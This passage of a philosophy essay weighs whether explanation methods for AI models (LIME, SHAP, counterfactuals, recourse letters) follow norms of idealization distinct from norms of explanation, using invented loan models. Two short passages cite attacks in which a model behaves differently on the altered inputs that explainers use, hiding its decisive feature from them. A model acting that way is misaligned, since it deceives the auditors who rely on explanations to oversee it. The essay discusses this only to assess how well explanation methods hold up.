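Setting both savings entries to zero leaves them equal, so h still approves, and income passes the retention test. But removing only the claim makes the entries differ, and h refuses. With k, the applicant has missed one payment. Removing that fact sets the number of missed payments to zero, which doesn't change the decision, so income passes elimination. Income isn't logically sufficient, though, because k refuses anyone who has missed two payments.

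For many models, the differences disappear. If a higher value on any feature never counts against an applicant, as with f, any set that passes the retention test with a baseline of zeros also passes the elimination test. If every feature is a yes-or-no fact and the applicant differs from the baseline on all of them, elimination is the same as logical sufficiency.

The probabilistic version of elimination is even closer to the norm Sullivan wants to distinguish it from. Suppose we remove a random subset of the irrelevant features, with every subset equally likely. The probability that the output stays the same is Watson and colleagues' probability of sufficiency, in a context that switches features to the baseline at random. Elimination holds exactly when this probability is 1, so Sullivan's rule for idealizations is a special case of her own example of a norm for explanations.

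Map and elimination are also closer to each other than she suggests. Suppose e satisfies map on every possible input and e's output never depends on the features in Y. Then b(x∖Y) = e(x∖Y) = e(x) = b(x), so removing Y doesn't change b's output either. The two rules differ when e and b agree imperfectly, when we have checked their agreement only on recorded cases, or when "irrelevant" means having a small weight. For example, the surrogate that relies on employment satisfies map only on the recorded cases.

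Neither rule captures the ideal of simplicity. A copy of the black box passes the map rule, and an explanation that calls every feature relevant passes the elimination rule because it leaves nothing to remove. Strevens's procedure continues until nothing more can be removed, so the elimination rule needs a minimality requirement. For the applicant (1,1,1), elimination with minimality gives either income and savings or income and a guarantor. These are the minimal sufficient reasons that explanation researchers already compute.

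Elimination even shares a fault with the retention test. With a baseline of zeros, an explanation on which every feature is irrelevant passes for every applicant f refuses. An approved applicant makes a better baseline. If removing a fact from (1,0,0) means replacing it with the corresponding value from (1,1,1), only income is irrelevant, and the lack of savings and of a guarantor remains as the reason.

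### Tests of elimination

Sullivan writes that she knows of no experimental test that captures elimination. That is fair if she means a test of LIME or SHAP that covers every subset of the irrelevant features. But closely related tests existed well before her paper. The retention test, from 2020, checks elimination for the largest subset, and Han and colleagues' 2022 test of the lowest-ranked features is similar. Methods that compute logically sufficient sets also predate the paper, and every set they find passes elimination.

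The full test is feasible for small models, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional irrelevant feature. A developer could test a random sample of subsets instead. If none of 3,000 random removals changes the output, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand of all possible removals would. That supports the probabilistic version of the rule, but the sample could still miss a single combination that changes the output.

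One failure can be shown without an experiment. In Létoffé and colleagues' model with two features, x1 has a Shapley value of 0 for the input (1,1). Anyone who takes this to mean that x1 is irrelevant and removes it will see the output change from 1 to 3/2, so the explanation fails elimination even though the Shapley value is exact.

As indirect evidence, Sullivan cites attacks in which Slack and colleagues hid a model's most important feature from LIME and SHAP. Their models behaved differently on the altered inputs these methods use. Elimination also relies on altered inputs, so a developer could try the same attack against it.

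### A rule for idealizing that comes from a theory of explanation

The overlap arises because Strevens's rule for idealizing follows from his theory of explanation. In that theory, an explanation consists of the factors that make a difference to what is being explained, so scientists may distort only the factors that make no difference. Sullivan uses this theory as her working hypothesis, so in her main example the norms of idealization can hardly be independent of the norms of explanation.

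The same is true of a looser rule from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober. In a passage that appears in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, they call an idealization harmless if correcting it "wouldn't make much difference in the predicted value", and add that harmless idealizations can be explanatory. Applied to a surrogate, this rule amounts to fidelity at the input in question. LIME's 0.89x1 gives 0.89 for (1,1,1), where f gives 1, so neglecting savings and the guarantor looks fairly harmless, but elimination rules out the same explanation.

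Potochnik's account supports Sullivan better, because it allows a good idealization to distort difference-makers. In one of her examples, physicists explain how atoms absorb light in a magnetic field by pretending that electrons follow fixed orbits. The pretence helps explain this absorption, but it would be unsuitable for explaining how electrons move within atoms.

Suppose, in a similar case with f, that a bank manager wants a one-line explanation of what drives approvals. "We lend to people with an adequate income" leaves out savings and guarantors, which decide some cases. Income alone isn't sufficient for approval, so the statement fails both elimination and logical sufficiency for (1,1,1). It could still meet Potochnik's criterion if the manager only needs the broad pattern and few applicants have an adequate income but neither savings nor a guarantor.

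Potochnik's criterion for idealizations belongs to an account of how explanations produce understanding, and on that account the manager's statement may also be a good explanation. The norm of idealization permits what the norm of explanation forbids only if we take the first norm from Potochnik and the second from Watson and colleagues or from Strevens, in which case the disagreement is between theories of explanation.

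A more promising argument for Sullivan is that people also idealize when they aren't explaining anything. Strevens (2020) asks what a model may safely omit or simplify when people will base decisions on its predictions. Strevens again answers that the model must describe whatever makes a difference, but looks for the notion of difference-making most relevant to forecasters and decision-makers. A norm for simplifying a forecasting model need not come from a theory of explanation. This helps Sullivan only if explanation methods have uses other than explaining.

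Other ideas from the philosophy of science could also supply a standard. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) adapts constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a good theory need not be literally true, but must be useful and empirically adequate, meaning roughly that it fits what people can observe. As a standard for explanations, this is close to map with usefulness added, and it has the same weak point. If the observations are only the recorded decisions, the surrogate that relies on employment is empirically adequate.

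### Justification, disclosure and purpose

Besides its rules, Sullivan's framework requires developers to justify a distortion, tell users about it and fit it to a purpose. A fidelity score doesn't measure whether they have done any of this.

The need for justification is clearest where a false assumption gives the right answer by luck, as the ideal gas law does for nitrogen at 190 bar. The same happens with lender h, where income passes the retention test only because removing two facts together hides the effect of removing either one. Testing for logical sufficiency also reveals this, but a justification can also show in advance where a distortion will become harmful. Physicists know that the terms they neglect grow as the volume of the gas shrinks, whereas LIME's zero for savings does not show where neglecting savings will become harmful.

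In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) treat this as a question about idealization. They accept a looser standard of checking, which a few queries to the black box might meet.

Yet people who start from explanation make similar demands. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig 2025) argues that when scientists use explanation methods to learn about the world, the results should be as testable as any other scientific explanation. Boge and Mosig use scurvy to show the value of an explanation. The British navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper tubes or replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had made it much less effective. Scientists could explain the failures only after they identified vitamin C. Knowing where a claim stops holding is part of what people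 want from an explanation, whether or not the explanation contains an idealization.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, says that an idealization must at minimum be labeled as one. Räz also warns that later work often drops the label, so people mistake the simplified account for the true one. Disclosure is harder with laypeople than with experts, because an approximate explanation can mislead them if nobody says how it departs from the full story, but saying so may cause the overload that the approximation was meant to prevent. Räz suggests that an expert could guide them through the difference, though this would take much more work than sending everyone the same text.

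All this is part of Räz's account, which requires explanations to be both graspable and grounded in fact. It also follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that explanations be true as people understand them. Suppose the lender writes, "Your income mattered most. We have left out savings and guarantors to keep this short." The applicant won't conclude that savings and guarantors are irrelevant, so the omission no longer causes a false belief.

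An explanation can get every feature right and still be worded as the wrong kind of explanation. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that giving someone's reasons presupposes that they have recognisable beliefs and concerns, which a black box lacks. Presenting an explanation method's output as the model's reasons therefore risks false expectations and over-reliance, and a causal description would be more appropriate.

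Fitness for a purpose is not a norm specific to idealization either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges explanations by how much they improve a decision, and applies this standard to two earlier studies of people working with an AI. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they had to judge the sentiment of a text, and most of the explanations added almost nothing useful to what people could already work out. The framework would have predicted no benefit in that study, which matches the result. So researchers can measure fitness for a purpose, and sometimes predict it, without a theory of idealization.

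Sullivan might reply that such work already treats explanations as models, whatever terms it uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes explanations as surrogate models that researchers fit for a task, and cites Potochnik as one of the philosophical sources of its pragmatic stance. But if the same work counts as evaluating both explanations and idealizations, it is hard to argue that the two have separate norms. The framework is still useful as a checklist, because a developer can report a fidelity score without considering any of these questions.

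*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychologists responded to a wave of false positives partly with pre-registration, which means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. Pre-registration would strengthen the checklist, because a lender that had to register the purpose of its explanations in advance couldn't choose a purpose later to suit its scores.

### Advice that leaves out the decisive feature

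Recourse is the best test of the thesis because advice on recourse isn't meant to explain. Sullivan allows such advice to omit or distort the main reason for a decision as long as people can act on the advice and know that it doesn't explain the decision.

Another invented lender approves everyone under 60, but approves older people only if they have both savings and a guarantor. It refuses a 65-year-old who has neither. Age is decisive, since the lender would have approved anyone under 60 with the same finances, and age belongs to every minimal sufficient reason for the refusal. But nobody can become younger, so the lender writes to the applicant, "If you had savings and a guarantor, we would approve you."

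The letter is a poor account of why the lender refused. Lacking savings and a guarantor isn't sufficient for a refusal, because a 40-year-old who lacks both gets the loan. The letter is still good advice. Sullivan can say that it fails a norm of explanation but passes a norm of idealization.

This reading has two problems. First, the letter makes a true claim about what the lender would do, so it meets the norm of faithfulness, and neither of the two changes is superfluous. Second, the letter omits age without misrepresenting it. Sullivan distinguishes leaving streets off the Underground map from straightening the tunnels, and omitting age is like leaving off the streets, so it isn't an idealization. The letter becomes a distortion only if the lender presents the advice as the reason for the refusal, and then it also violates the norm of faithfulness.

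The letter omits information that the applicant may need for another purpose. Someone who wants to contest the decision would want to know that the lender penalizes people over 60. Sullivan recognizes that recourse can hide bias in this way, and she and Philippe Verreault-Julien have proposed treating recourse as a recommendation. An American lender couldn't send the letter in place of the required notice of principal reasons.

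Sullivan's second point about recourse is stronger. An explanation of a decision has to be right about the black box, while advice also has to be right about the world. The original lender, f, refuses an applicant with features (0,1,0), who has savings but no adequate income. "With an adequate income, you would be approved" is true of f. But suppose the applicant finds a better job in another city and spends the savings on the move. Their features are now (1,0,0), and f refuses them again.

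Leaving out the link between income and savings did no harm when the aim was to explain f, which leaves it out too, but it ruins the advice. Sullivan concludes that recourse needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on the others. She cites a survey in which Karimi and colleagues found that most work on recourse doesn't aim for one. She thinks that a probabilistic method from the same group, which works with imperfect causal knowledge, might succeed.

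Oh and Jin support her on this gap, and they come closer to a reply than other recent work. They accept that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but they object to her calling the relation between an explanation and a black box a "model-model" link. They prefer "model-of-model", because the explanation represents only the black box, and the older name encourages people to treat the explanation as another representation of the world. By their argument, even a perfect account of f contains no information about how moving house affects savings.

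Oh and Jin don't discuss whether idealization has norms of its own, but they say that philosophers who write about idealization agree that fidelity can't account for its value. They overstate the agreement. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik reports that all sides accept some requirement of truth, approximate truth or accuracy, although they disagree about how to state it.

The gap between the model and the world shows that good advice must meet a standard that good explanations of a model need not. It is less clear that this standard is a norm of idealization, since completely accurate advice must meet it too. As a partial remedy, an explanation can mention the variables that it assumes nobody will interfere with, as *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) recommends. The lender could write, "With an adequate income, and if you keep your savings, we would approve you." The applicant knows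 what the move will cost, so the lender doesn't need a causal model of the applicant's life to prevent the mistake.

### Several explanations at once

When methods fail as minimalist idealizations, Sullivan suggests using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together as a multiple-model idealization. Chemists similarly use both valence bond theory and molecular orbital theory, two theories of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions. Each explanation could then meet a less demanding rule. A set of methods might also be harder to fool, since Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, though attacks on SHAP did affect LIME.

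Sullivan notes that someone has to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations and that several at once can confuse people, so the approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

For the applicant (1,1,1), savings fail the but-for test, have a Shapley value of 1/6 and belong to a minimal sufficient reason. These results don't conflict if each is stated with the question it answers. Averaging the first two, with the failed test counted as 0, would give savings a score of 1/12, which answers neither question. So labeling each explanation with its question matters more than finding a formula to combine them, and the norm of faithfulness already requires each explanation to make a definite claim.

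Labelling an explanation doesn't make it acceptable if it gives a wrong answer to its own question. An explanation that belongs to a set may have to cover less, but its claims must still be true. If one explanation in the set wrongly lists employment among the features f uses, adding better explanations doesn't make it acceptable, and a vote among them could give the wrong result if most of the methods learned from the same records.

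Potochnik's work suggests a condition that norms for single explanations don't include. A set of explanations should start from several questions, and whoever assembles it should be able to say which explanation answers which question. In North America, for example, mountain bluebirds settle early in areas burned by wildfire, and western bluebirds later displace them. Biologists might ask what draws western bluebirds to a new area, why some of them stay behind, or why they are the more aggressive species. Each question justifies different simplifications, so the resulting accounts don't compete. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed started instead from several methods and one prediction. The condition would apply equally to a set of explanations without any distortions.

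Sullivan also considers whether explanation methods involve a kind of idealization that science lacks. Scientists usually ignore local details to find a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts a model's general behaviour to describe one decision. She wonders whether this is a new practice of "hasty generalization", and she insists that developers can't make it legitimate just by naming it. To justify it, they would have to say when people may apply one applicant's explanation to another. Günther and colleagues' theorems suggest that this will be hard unless people already know that the model is fairly simple.
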